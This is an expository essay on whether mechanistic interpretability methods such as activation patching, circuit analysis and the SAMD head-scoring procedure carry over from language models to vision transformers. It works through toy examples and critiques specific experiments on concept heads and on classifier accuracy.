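# Do mechanisms found in language models carry over to vision transformers?

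## What would it mean for a mechanism to carry over from language to vision?

The transformer is a neural network design that processes its input as a sequence of pieces called tokens. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images "with the fewest possible modifications". Given enough training data, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, which were then the standard design for image recognition. A vision transformer, or ViT, therefore has almost the same parts as a language model, connected in almost the same way.

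Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those parts compute. Most of its current methods come from work on language models. Because the parts match, researchers can apply these methods to a ViT with modest changes, and several groups have done so. What their results show depends on what "carry over" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

The field began with images. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the online journal Distill's Circuits thread in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They found neurons that respond to curves at one orientation, and worked out from the weights how the network builds these from simpler line and curve detectors. They called a set of connected features a circuit. They also conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks",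 which they called universality. They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. It consisted of finding curve detectors and one other family of low-level features in several image networks, all of them convolutional. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to transformer language models, starting with toy models of one or two layers. Work on ViTs returns to images, but with tools made for text and a different architecture from InceptionV1's.

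### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At a given token position, layer $l$ updates it like this:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

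Here $r_{l-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m_l$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network).

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the positions it can attend to, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Where a head reads from can be separated from what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues rely heavily on this in their analysis. The MLP processes each position separately, so it moves no information between them.

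After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with the row for "Rome" is the score, or logit, for "Rome" as the next token.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The logit for "Rome" is therefore also a sum, with one term per component. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this slightly, and researchers usually treat the scale as fixed.) GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads in twelve layers, plus twelve MLPs. Each component's output reaches all the later ones through the stream, and *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 of these connections.

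### The same stream in an image classifier

A ViT cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, or 49 if each is 32 pixels wide. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra token in front of the patches, the CLS token (for "class"), whose starting vector is also learned. This token collects information from the patches over successive layers, and the classifier uses only this token's output.

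From there on the equation is the same. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) gives it for ViTs, and *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) uses one version for both kinds of model. ViT-Base also has twelve layers of twelve heads, 144 in total, the same as GPT-2 small.

Such a classifier is usually trained on ImageNet, whose standard version holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "zebra" and "tabby cat". Its last step multiplies the CLS token's final vector by a matrix with one row per class. Each class row serves the same purpose as a word's row in a language model's unembedding matrix. Researchers on language models had already multiplied intermediate vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which words scored highest partway through the model. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*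 (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) did the same with the class rows, which it calls class prototypes, and applied them to the patch tokens as well as the CLS token. In the last layer of a ViT with 32-pixel patches, the correct class scored highest for about 61% of patch tokens, although training never ties a patch directly to a label. Cutting the attention between patches lowered the figure to 0.12%, which shows that the patches had been getting their class information from one another.

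So a good deal lines up. Some things do not, and they come back in nearly every experiment on ViTs.

Words are discrete, so a person can swap "Colosseum" for "Louvre" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Images are harder to edit this way because pixel values vary continuously and an object such as a zebra covers many patches, so no single token stands for it. To get a matching picture without the object, Żukowska and colleagues used a dataset whose makers had masked it out and filled the hole with plausible background, a process called inpainting. Another model therefore produced the comparison image, which may contain that model's errors.

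Attention also differs, in that a position in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, while every patch in a ViT can attend to every other from the first layer. (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for this work, call both kinds "decoder-only", the usual name for the one-way design, but the original ViT is a two-way encoder.) This affects any mechanism defined in terms of a "previous" token, because a token in a text has one predecessor, while a patch has neighbours on every side.

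The training objectives also differ. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, while a classifier learns to predict one label for the whole image. Many vision models are trained without class labels. OpenAI trained CLIP, for example, to match images with their captions. To classify with CLIP, researchers compare the image's vector with the vector of a text such as a class name, and that text vector takes the place of the class row.

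The most consequential difference may be that a language model's vocabulary provides names for both its inputs and its outputs. Many language models use the same matrix for both, as Vilas and colleagues point out, so researchers can put intermediate values into words with some confidence. In a ViT, only the 1,000 output classes have names. None of them corresponds to a curved edge or a patch of fur, so researchers have to label these another way. One option is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features, and then look at the images that activate each feature.

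### Finding components and testing them

A language model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" answers "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this prompt to explain how to find the parts of the model responsible for the answer.

Attribution means scoring components by how much they contribute. The logit is a sum, so the simplest way is to take the dot product of each head's output with the row for "Rome" and rank the heads. This takes little compute, but it counts only what a head adds directly to the logit. An early head that retrieves "Colosseum" for later components to use may score close to zero.

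For this reason researchers also intervene, changing a component's output during a run and observing the effect on the answer. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which replaces the output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the component mattered. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a common objection that zeros and averages push the network into states far from any it reaches on real inputs. Ablation also doesn't show why the component mattered. It might have carried information about the landmark, or only the fact that the sentence is in English.

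Activation patching distinguishes components that carry information about the landmark from those that carry information about the language. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. To find components that carry information about the language, the researcher would use saved values from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

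Patching altered values into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching normal values into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient, and the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling just one changes nothing, and a researcher who runs only that test will conclude that neither matters. Language models contain such backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed, so disabling a component usually still has a visible but smaller effect.

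Patching can also miss parts of a mechanism, because it traces only what differs between the two inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which both prompts in each pair used the same variable name. Patching missed the part of the network that copies the name to the end of the prompt, but replacing activations with their averages revealed it. Patching between the zebra picture and its inpainted version would likewise miss anything the classifier does with grass, because the grass is in both pictures.

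A circuit, in current usage, is a small part of the network's graph of components and connections that suffices for one behaviour. To test one, researchers leave its connections intact, overwrite all the others with values from the altered input, and measure how well the model still performs. Faithfulness is how much of the performance remains. Żukowska and colleagues count a circuit $E_C$ as faithful for a task if

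$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where $M$ is a performance measure such as accuracy, $E$ is the full set of connections and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Suppose a ViT recognises 90 of 100 zebra pictures, and 88 when it has only the circuit to work with. The loss is two points, and with a tolerance of five the circuit passes. Passing does not make it the smallest such circuit, or the only one.

### Method, organisation, mechanism

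The most modest claim is that a *method* transfers, meaning that a procedure from language-model research runs on a ViT and gives useful results. The shared equation nearly guarantees that the procedure will run, so the evidence has to come from the results. The components that the method picks should affect the behaviour more than the same number of randomly chosen components, and this should hold on images that weren't used to pick them. For circuits, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a fuller standard, in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. A study could meet all these criteria without anyone knowing what the components compute.

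A stronger claim is that *organisation* transfers, so that both kinds of model divide up their work in a similar way. Su and colleagues rank heads by how closely their outputs align with a vector for a concept. They report that between three and ten heads matter for each concept they examined, in both language models and a ViT, though they chose the cut-off after looking at the scores. The heads for "tabby cat" are mainly in the ViT's final layers, and those for "French" are in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. But most of the heads for "safety", meaning the refusal of harmful requests, are in the middle of Meta's Llama 2 7B, so concept heads are not always late even in language models. A class row is also used only at the very end of the network, so a search for heads that write along it will probably favour late ones whatever the model is doing. Supporting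 a claim about organisation would take the same measurement with the same cut-off on several models of each kind, and some reason to think that the measurement did not create the pattern.

Comparing language models with each other gives a baseline for comparing them with ViTs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. He then studied how heads that attend to the immediately preceding token develop during training in four small Pythia language models, with nine random seeds for each. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more, even between models with the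 same design and data. If depth varies that easily, the depth of a ViT's heads is only weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

The strongest claim is that a particular mechanism transfers, meaning that both models carry out the same algorithm. Testing this claim requires describing the algorithm without reference to words or pixels, then finding each step in both models. Induction, the best-studied mechanism in language models, is an example. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, the model predicts "B". One attention head marks each token with the token before it. A later head attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. Each step gives a testable prediction. For instance, disabling the marking should make the copying fail even though the second head is intact. To run that test on a ViT, researchers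 must first decide what "the token before" means on a grid of patches.

The description also has to be specific enough that it could be wrong. Vilas and colleagues treat the MLPs in both language models and ViTs as key-value memories. Each key detects a pattern, and its paired value is added to the residual stream. In one language model, a key responded to text about television shows, and its value promoted words like "episode" and "season". ViTs also fit this description, but so would any network with an MLP of that form, because the description restates the MLP's formula. We can therefore learn something about the architecture from this match, but little about what the models learned in training.

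A method can work on both language models and vision transformers without showing that they share a mechanism, mainly because such methods don't depend on the mechanism. Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream whatever they compute, so researchers can rank heads or switch them off without knowing how they work. For example, removing three heads from an image classifier and three from a language model may make each model lose a concept, even though the two sets of heads compute their outputs in unrelated ways.

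Patching experiments leave room for rival explanations even inside a single model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work this out for a component A that feeds a component B. Let the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs, and let the connection be a straight line, so that B settles at $b = ma + c$ when a researcher patches A. When the researcher patches B instead, A stays at its normal value $a_0$. All the states in these experiments lie on one of two lines. Now take any account $f(a,b)$ of how the model's answer depends on the two components, and compare it with

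$$f(a,b) + \lambda\,(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The added term is zero on both lines, so the two accounts agree on every experiment that patches one component at a time. They can disagree when both components change together. If the candidate accounts are limited to cubic polynomials, the differences that single-component patching cannot detect take up 30% of the dimensions of the candidate space with two components and 71.4% with five.

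In real networks, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches did constrain the candidate accounts to some degree in all 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of those runs, though, the interaction that the connection predicts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components. They also tested whether changing an upstream head alters a downstream head's effect in a well-known GPT-2 small circuit, the one that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. So a measured effect can hold up when other parts of the circuit change, but finding that out took a separate experiment within one model.

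It is also unsafe to infer that two mechanisms differ because their circuits do. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, changing only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model, and internal values from one condition could replace those from another. The tests could detect a real difference, because the same pipeline distinguished two separate rules that the researchers had trained small transformers to follow. Two circuits with different wiring can thus do the same computation inside one language model, so a ViT circuit that looks nothing like its counterpart in a language model might still implement the same algorithm.

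## How can one method find the attention heads behind a concept in both kinds of model?

Su and colleagues built Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), a procedure that uses the same scoring step on a language model and a ViT. The user supplies a vector that represents a concept and some inputs that contain the concept. SAMD returns a short list of attention heads whose outputs point in roughly the same direction as the vector. The preprint dates from June 2025, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

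### From the logit lens to a score for heads

The idea comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published on LessWrong in 2020. The logit lens compares the residual stream partway through a language model with each word's row in the unembedding matrix. Vilas and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, using class rows in place of word rows.

Su and colleagues replaced both halves of this comparison. The whole stream mixes the outputs of every component so far, so they used the output of one head at a time. And where the logit lens has a word's row, they put any vector $v_c$ that stands for a concept $c$. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

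$$S_{l,h}(c) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_{l,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of example inputs, and $a_{l,h}(p)$ is what the head adds to the stream on input $p$ at one chosen token position. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Su and colleagues call the $K$ highest-scoring heads the concept's module. The model needs to process each example only once, because a single pass gives the outputs of all the heads.

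Suppose a small classifier has three heads and a stream with just two dimensions, and that the vector for "tabby cat" is $v = (1, 0)$. Two photographs of tabby cats might give these results:

| Head | Output, photo 1 | Output, photo 2 | Cosines | Mean cosine | Mean dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.08, 0.06) | (0.10, 0) | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | (6, 8) | (8, 6) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 7 |
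| C | (3, −4) | (−3, 4) | 0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With $K = 2$, the module consists of heads A and B. Head C is left out because its output points towards $v$ on one photograph and away from it on the other, so its cosines cancel.

The last column gives the simpler score, which is the head's direct contribution to the logit if $v$ is the class row. B contributes about 78 times as much as A. The cosine doesn't reflect this difference because it divides out the length of a head's output. With $K = 1$, SAMD would return only A, and switching A off would change almost nothing. Su and colleagues justify the cosine by hypothesizing that a higher value means a closer match in meaning. That may be true, but a head can match a concept closely and still add too little to affect the answer.

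### Three kinds of concept vector

For images, the classifier already contains a vector for each class. Su and colleagues used its row for "tabby cat" as the vector for tabby cats and measured the heads' outputs at the CLS token.

A word's row would be the closest counterpart in a language model, but it stands for a single token, and a concept such as French covers many. So Su and colleagues used two other kinds of vector. One comes from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors called decoder directions, one for each active feature. If a feature is active mainly on French text, its decoder direction can stand for French.

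This works only if somebody has worked out what the feature responds to. Su and colleagues knew of only one public set of features with such labels, made for Gemma 2 2B, so they used that model. They picked the features labelled "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French", and kept as example inputs the prompts on which a feature reached more than 80% of its maximum strength.

The other kind of vector is a difference of means. Researchers average the residual stream over prompts that have some property, average it again over prompts that lack it, and subtract:

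$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} r_l(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} r_l(p)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as being in English. For their reasoning vector, Su and colleagues used no contrasting set and subtracted nothing. The vector is the average stream over the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. It therefore includes everything those questions have in common, such as being in English and ending in a question, and it is unclear how much of it concerns reasoning.

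The set-ups were as follows:

| Concept | Model | Heads in model | Concept vector | Examples | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" and three others | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 208 | SAE decoder direction | about 100 prompts each | 5 |
| Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,024 | mean, no contrast | 100 maths questions | 5 |
| Reasoning | Gemma 7B | 448 | mean, no contrast | 100 maths questions | 5 |
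| An ImageNet class | ViT-B/32 | 144 | class row | 200 training images | 3 |

These vectors also belong to different depths of the network. The classifier applies the class row after the last layer. A decoder direction belongs to the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs, so a head in a later layer cannot have helped produce the feature there, even if its cosine similarity is high. A mean can come from any layer, though Su and colleagues describe the last token in the final layer as the typical choice.

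The preprint uses class rows only on the ViT and the other two kinds of vector only on language models. If the "tabby cat" heads and the "French" heads differ, the cause could therefore be the models or the vectors. A difference of means would work in both, comparing tabby cats with other animals in the ViT and French prompts with English ones in the language model. This experiment would take little compute, and it would rule out the kind of vector as the cause of any difference.

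### Where the heads are

The "French" heads, like those for "tabby cat", are late in their network: all five are in layer 15 or later of Gemma's 26.

Su and colleagues take each result to confirm earlier work. For images, they cite the finding that vision networks detect edges first and more abstract things later. For French, they cite *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. It proposed that a language model first converts a non-English question into English, works on it in English in the middle layers, and switches back to the original language only at the end. Finding "French" heads in the late layers would fit this account.

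Finding late heads has other possible explanations too. For images, one is that comparing heads with the class row favours those near the end of the network. A head in layer 2 that responds to fur, for example, has to write its result in a direction that layers 3 and 4 can use, and nothing in training pushes that direction towards the row for "tabby cat". Its cosine with that row could be close to zero even if the classifier depended heavily on the head. To show that early layers handle edges and late ones handle cats, researchers would have to compare the early heads with vectors for edges.

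Reading only the CLS token narrows the search further. SAMD doesn't score a head for passing class information between patches, even if a later head then copies the result to the CLS token.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different search and finds concepts at the opposite end of the network. It groups SAE features that are active together, and reports that most of the components for concepts appear from the first layer, while those for more abstract relations are concentrated in later layers. The two findings needn't conflict, because a model has to recognise "France" in its input and may later have to write French words, and it does these two jobs in separate places. Where a concept is located therefore depends on which job is meant, and a class row specifies the output.

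Su and colleagues repeated the search on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, before its training as a chat assistant, and found the same heads as in the chat version in 19 of the 20 places in the four modules. They interpret this as support for the view that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first, long stage of training. But a head could keep its rank while its effect on the answer changed, so the overlap mainly shows that the ranking is stable under modest changes to the weights.

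### Scaling the heads in a language model

To check the modules, Su and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the selected heads by a number $s$ and left the rest of the model alone. With $M$ for the module, the update of the residual stream becomes

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

A scaling factor of $s = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, and $s = 0$ turns the heads off. Scaling the heads is equivalent to rescaling about 0.1% of the model's weights.

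In the clearest result, Su and colleagues gave Gemma the 3,188 questions of FQuAD, a French question-answering dataset. Gemma normally answered 85.35% of them in French. Setting $s = -1$ for the five "French" heads reduced this to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself, by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the stream, reduced it to 3.98% after a search for the best multiple. Scaling the five heads therefore suppressed French slightly more than steering with the vector used to select them, and it required no search over $s$.

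The French experiment used $s = -1$, which reverses the heads' outputs. Setting $s = 0$ would switch them off, which can have a very different effect. In the toy classifier, the three heads add 9.08 to the logit for "tabby cat" on the first photograph. Switching off A and B leaves 3, but reversing them gives −3.08, because they now lower the logit. SAMD picks heads whose outputs point along the concept vector, so reversing them subtracts something close to that vector, as SAE steering also does. The French result shows that reversing the five heads strongly affects the answer's language. It doesn't show whether Gemma needs those heads to answer in French, which a run at $s = 0$ would test.

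The preprint also has no random control for French, such as reversing the signs of five other heads from the same layers. I expect this would garble the text more often than it would produce fluent English, but testing it would take little compute.

One sample output does not fit well with the idea that these heads translate a finished answer. When asked in French what the current language was, the unmodified model answered in French that it was French. With the heads reversed, it answered in English that the language of the prompt was English. If the heads only translated an English draft into French, reversing them should have left the content unchanged and produced "The language of this prompt is French". A single exchange proves little, but it suggests that the heads carry information about which language is in use, and that later components use this information for more than choosing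 words.

The heads may not be specific to French either. According to an online summary of the conference version, Su and colleagues found identical modules for French and Spanish and extended the result to Chinese, German and Arabic. *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) scored heads differently in three language models and found some specific to one language and others that served languages in general. If French and Spanish give the same five heads, the heads in Gemma's "French" module probably serve languages in general, and the module is named for the vector that Su and colleagues started from. The same could happen with image classes. The three heads that score highest for "tabby cat" might also score highest for every other cat, and a search that uses only photographs of tabbies would not show this.

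The evidence for the other three concepts consists of sample answers. With the "dog" heads reversed, Gemma named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, its list of five Californian cities began with New York City, London and Chicago. Su and colleagues suspect that the "San Francisco" SAE feature covers Californian geography as well as the city, and that the module is therefore just as imprecise.

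Amplifying a module mostly made the model repeat itself. In one case, it listed San Francisco four times when the module's output was multiplied by 10,000. A factor that large should overwhelm everything else in the residual stream, but the text stayed readable, possibly because Gemma 2 rescales each attention block's output before adding it to the stream.

The results for reasoning are much weaker. Multiplying the outputs of the five "reasoning" heads by 1.4 raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 84.61% to 85.44%, and a factor of 1.2 raised Gemma 7B's from 54.36% to 56.71%. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, these gains amount to 11 more correct answers for Llama and 31 for Gemma. Su and colleagues chose both factors with a grid search, and picking the best of several settings tends to raise a score by luck alone unless the search uses separate questions. On MBPP+, a programming test, the same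 change lowered Llama's score by 1.8 points and raised Gemma's by 1.0. If a 1.8-point change on an unrelated test is not significant, a 0.83-point gain on GSM8K is hard to count as an improvement in reasoning.

The summary of the conference version also reports that amplification raised accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 39.78% to 40.58%. This is some evidence that the heads aren't tied to GSM8K's wording, though the gain is again less than one point. Gemma 7B's 31 extra answers remain the best sign that the module helps with arithmetic problems at all.

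### Does a high score pick out the right heads?

SAMD always returns $K$ heads, regardless of their scores, and Su and colleagues chose $K$ by looking for a gap in a plot of the sorted scores. For the ViT, they show these plots for six classes: "tabby cat" and the first five classes in ImageNet's list, which are all fish. They then used three heads for every class. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks a language model's heads by a related concept score, with no built-in threshold. It also computes the same kind of score for the prompt's format and alphabet, so that a head that only tracks a question's layout isn't mistaken for one that tracks its meaning.

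Choosing a cut-off requires an estimate of how high a head would score by chance. In a stream of 768 dimensions, the width of ViT-B/32, the cosine between two random directions typically lies within about 0.04 of zero. That is too low a threshold for real heads, because their outputs occupy a small part of the space and many heads add much the same vector on every input. If this constant vector happens to lie near the row for "tabby cat", the head will score well for that concept on images of tabby cats, but it would score just as well on images of lorries. SAMD can't detect this because it averages only over examples of the concept.

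*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) includes a control for this problem. For each head, it tests whether the concept increases attention between positions that contain it and whether the head writes the concept back into the stream. It then compares each head with 5,000 random directions drawn to match the statistics of the model's activations. Because the best of many heads will score well by chance, it also repeats the search for the best head on every random draw. Every concept still had at least one head that passed both tests, with a median of six heads per concept and a maximum of nine. These numbers are close to the values of $K$ that Su and colleagues chose by eye. So the claim that a few heads stand out for each concept may well be right, even though SAMD gives no way to check it for a particular concept.

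Su and colleagues state that their attribution is not causal. A module could include heads that don't matter and miss others that do, and they don't analyze how the list of heads would change with different examples.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows how much similarity and causal effect can differ as ways of ranking attention heads. The researchers ranked the heads of four language models both ways, using relations between words, such as "antonym" or "singular to plural", as the concepts. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation for the model to continue, and the same relations appeared in English, in another language (French or Spanish) and as multiple-choice questions. In the similarity ranking, a head scored highly if its outputs were alike whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. For the causal ranking, the researchers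 used activation patching. They scrambled the examples so that the relation disappeared, restored one head's normal output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models. Among the top 100, the overlap ranged from 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B to 39 in Qwen2.5 7B. The two kinds of head were in similar layers, so the methods would have appeared to agree in a plot of average scores by depth.

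Opiełka and colleagues added the summed output of each set of heads to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B. One test prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty", for which the model favoured the French translation. Adding the patching heads' output from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Their output from French prompts instead promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and their output from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket. The similarity heads' output raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from the English prompts, 54 from the French and 35 from the multiple-choice. Across the other relations, the similarity heads generally had smaller effects than the patching heads, but those effects weakened less when the prompt format changed.

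SAMD scores a head by how closely its outputs align with a given vector, whereas Opiełka and colleagues measured how closely a head's outputs resemble one another. When the vector is a class row, alignment is directly linked to the logit by arithmetic, so SAMD should track causal effect better on a classifier than their similarity score did on language models. It should also track causal effect better with a class row than with the reasoning vector, which has no such link to the right answer. The link still depends on the length of a head's output, which the cosine leaves out, so only an intervention can show whether the three heads matter. Su and colleagues ran one on the ViT by scaling the heads for every ImageNet class, but they did not compare those heads with random ones. *Head Pursuit* (2025) includes that control for the heads it selects in a vision-language model, using random heads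 from the same layers.

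## What does suppressing a concept's heads do to a classifier's accuracy?

Su and colleagues used Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI), the scaling procedure they applied to Gemma's "French" heads, to test the heads they found in the vision transformer. The classifier was ViT-B/32, trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. For each class, they lowered the scaling factor $s$ from 1 to −1 on the three heads (of 144) in its module, and measured the error rate on images of that class and on the full validation set.

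Accuracy on the target class fell to 0%, while accuracy on the full set changed little when averaged over all 1,000 choices of target. The effect on the full set varied by target, and for some targets the error rose. Su and colleagues plot four targets from the two extremes of overall error ("sandbar", "desk", "scuba diver" and "lighter"). They guess that the extra errors fall on classes similar to the target, but did not check which classes lost accuracy.

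### Switching heads off and reversing them

A class score is a sum, so it splits into the part $d_c$ that the three heads add for class $c$ and the part $u_c$ that comes from everything else:

$$z_c(s) = u_c + s\,d_c$$

This includes only the heads' direct contribution to the score. Later components also take the altered residual stream as input, and changes in their output could turn the straight line into a curve. The curvature should be slight for a class like "tabby cat", whose heads are mostly in the final layers.

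Suppose the classifier sees a photograph of a tabby cat, and that only three classes are in the running:

| | Tabby cat | Tiger cat | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the three heads | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Added by everything else | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Score at $s = 1$ | 11 | 8 | −1 |
| Score at $s = 0$ | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Score at $s = -1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With the three heads switched off ($s = 0$), the classifier still labels this photograph "tabby cat", although the heads supplied most of that class's lead. As $s$ drops below zero, the top class changes to "tiger cat" at −0.5 and to "teapot" at −0.8. At −1, the correct class has the lowest score of the three.

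The classifier gives an absurd answer at $s = -1$ because the information about the cat is still present but now lowers the "tabby cat" score. If the three heads add almost nothing to that score on photographs of other things, it will be unusually low only on photographs of tabbies, and anyone who knew about the reversal could use the low score to identify them. Setting $s = 0$ removes the heads' contribution, but this can still understate their importance if other heads compensate.

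SAMI's range of $s$ passes through zero, but Su and colleagues attribute the 0% to scaling the heads down without tying it to a particular value of $s$. The result therefore does not show that three heads hold all of the classifier's information about a class. Accuracy on a class falls to 0% when, for every image of it, some other class scores higher. With 999 other classes, some of them very similar, moderate suppression may be enough.

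The direction of the effect was also close to guaranteed. The search picks heads whose outputs point along the class row, so lowering $s$ lowers the class's score, at least on images like those used in the search. It is also easy to reach 0% by other means. Subtracting a large constant from the "tabby cat" score would stop the classifier from ever giving that answer, without changing the ranking of the other 999 classes.

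On average, reversing the three best-matching heads changed some of the classifier's answers without ruining its accuracy across all classes. Both findings are informative because neither was guaranteed. The cosine ignores the length of a head's output, so these heads could have added too little to change any answers. They could also have served so many classes that reversing them made the whole classifier fail.

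A large effect from reversing 3 of ViT-B/32's 144 heads is less surprising if few heads directly affect the class score. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured direct effects in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a large CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference. If ViT-B/32 is similar, most of a class's score comes from the 48 heads in its last four layers, and any three of those heads would matter more than "3 of 144" suggests. Reversing three random heads from those layers would show whether they do.

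### What average accuracy leaves out

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. Getting every tabby cat wrong lowers a classifier's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An almost flat curve for overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the other classes were unaffected.

Suppose a classifier gets 40 of the 50 validation images right in every ImageNet class, and reversing the "tabby cat" heads makes it misclassify all 40 of those tabbies. It also misclassifies half of the images it had got right for each of the four other domestic cats (tiger, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian). These 120 new mistakes lower its overall accuracy from 80% to 79.76%. The drop would be barely visible on a plot for the whole validation set, although the classifier would have become very poor at recognising cats.

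The same arithmetic can test the guess about similar classes. If overall error rises by one point, the classifier has made at least 500 new mistakes. The target class accounts for at most 50, so the remaining 450 or more must come from at least nine other classes. The five domestic cat classes together have only 250 images, so if reversing the "tabby cat" heads raised overall error by more than half a point, the damage would have spread beyond domestic cats.

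Suppressing a concept's heads should also lower accuracy on similar classes, because their rows in the final matrix probably point in similar directions, so a head that writes along one also writes along the other. In the table above, accuracy falls by 12 points for "tabby cat" and 8 for "tiger cat" when $s$ goes from $1$ to $-1$. Some neighbouring classes could gain instead, because a tiger cat that the classifier used to mistake for a tabby may now get the right label. These gains and losses cancel in the average. Measuring each class's accuracy before and after the intervention would separate them and show whether the classes with the most similar rows lose the most.

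Su and colleagues did not test amplification on images, where they stopped at $s = 1$. In language models, amplifying a module mostly produced repetition. In a classifier, amplifying the module for "tabby cat" would probably make the model give that answer more often, which could raise accuracy on tabbies but lower it on similar-looking cats.

### Reversing heads in a model that answers in words

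Basile, Maiorca and colleagues ran the missing random control in *Head Pursuit*, but on a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Its image encoder turns a picture into tokens, which a language model, Mistral 7B, reads along with a question. The researchers gave the model an image and a list of possible class names and asked it to reply with one of them. They altered heads only in the language model, so their results concern how a language model uses an image encoder's output and are only weak evidence of how a ViT recognises anything.

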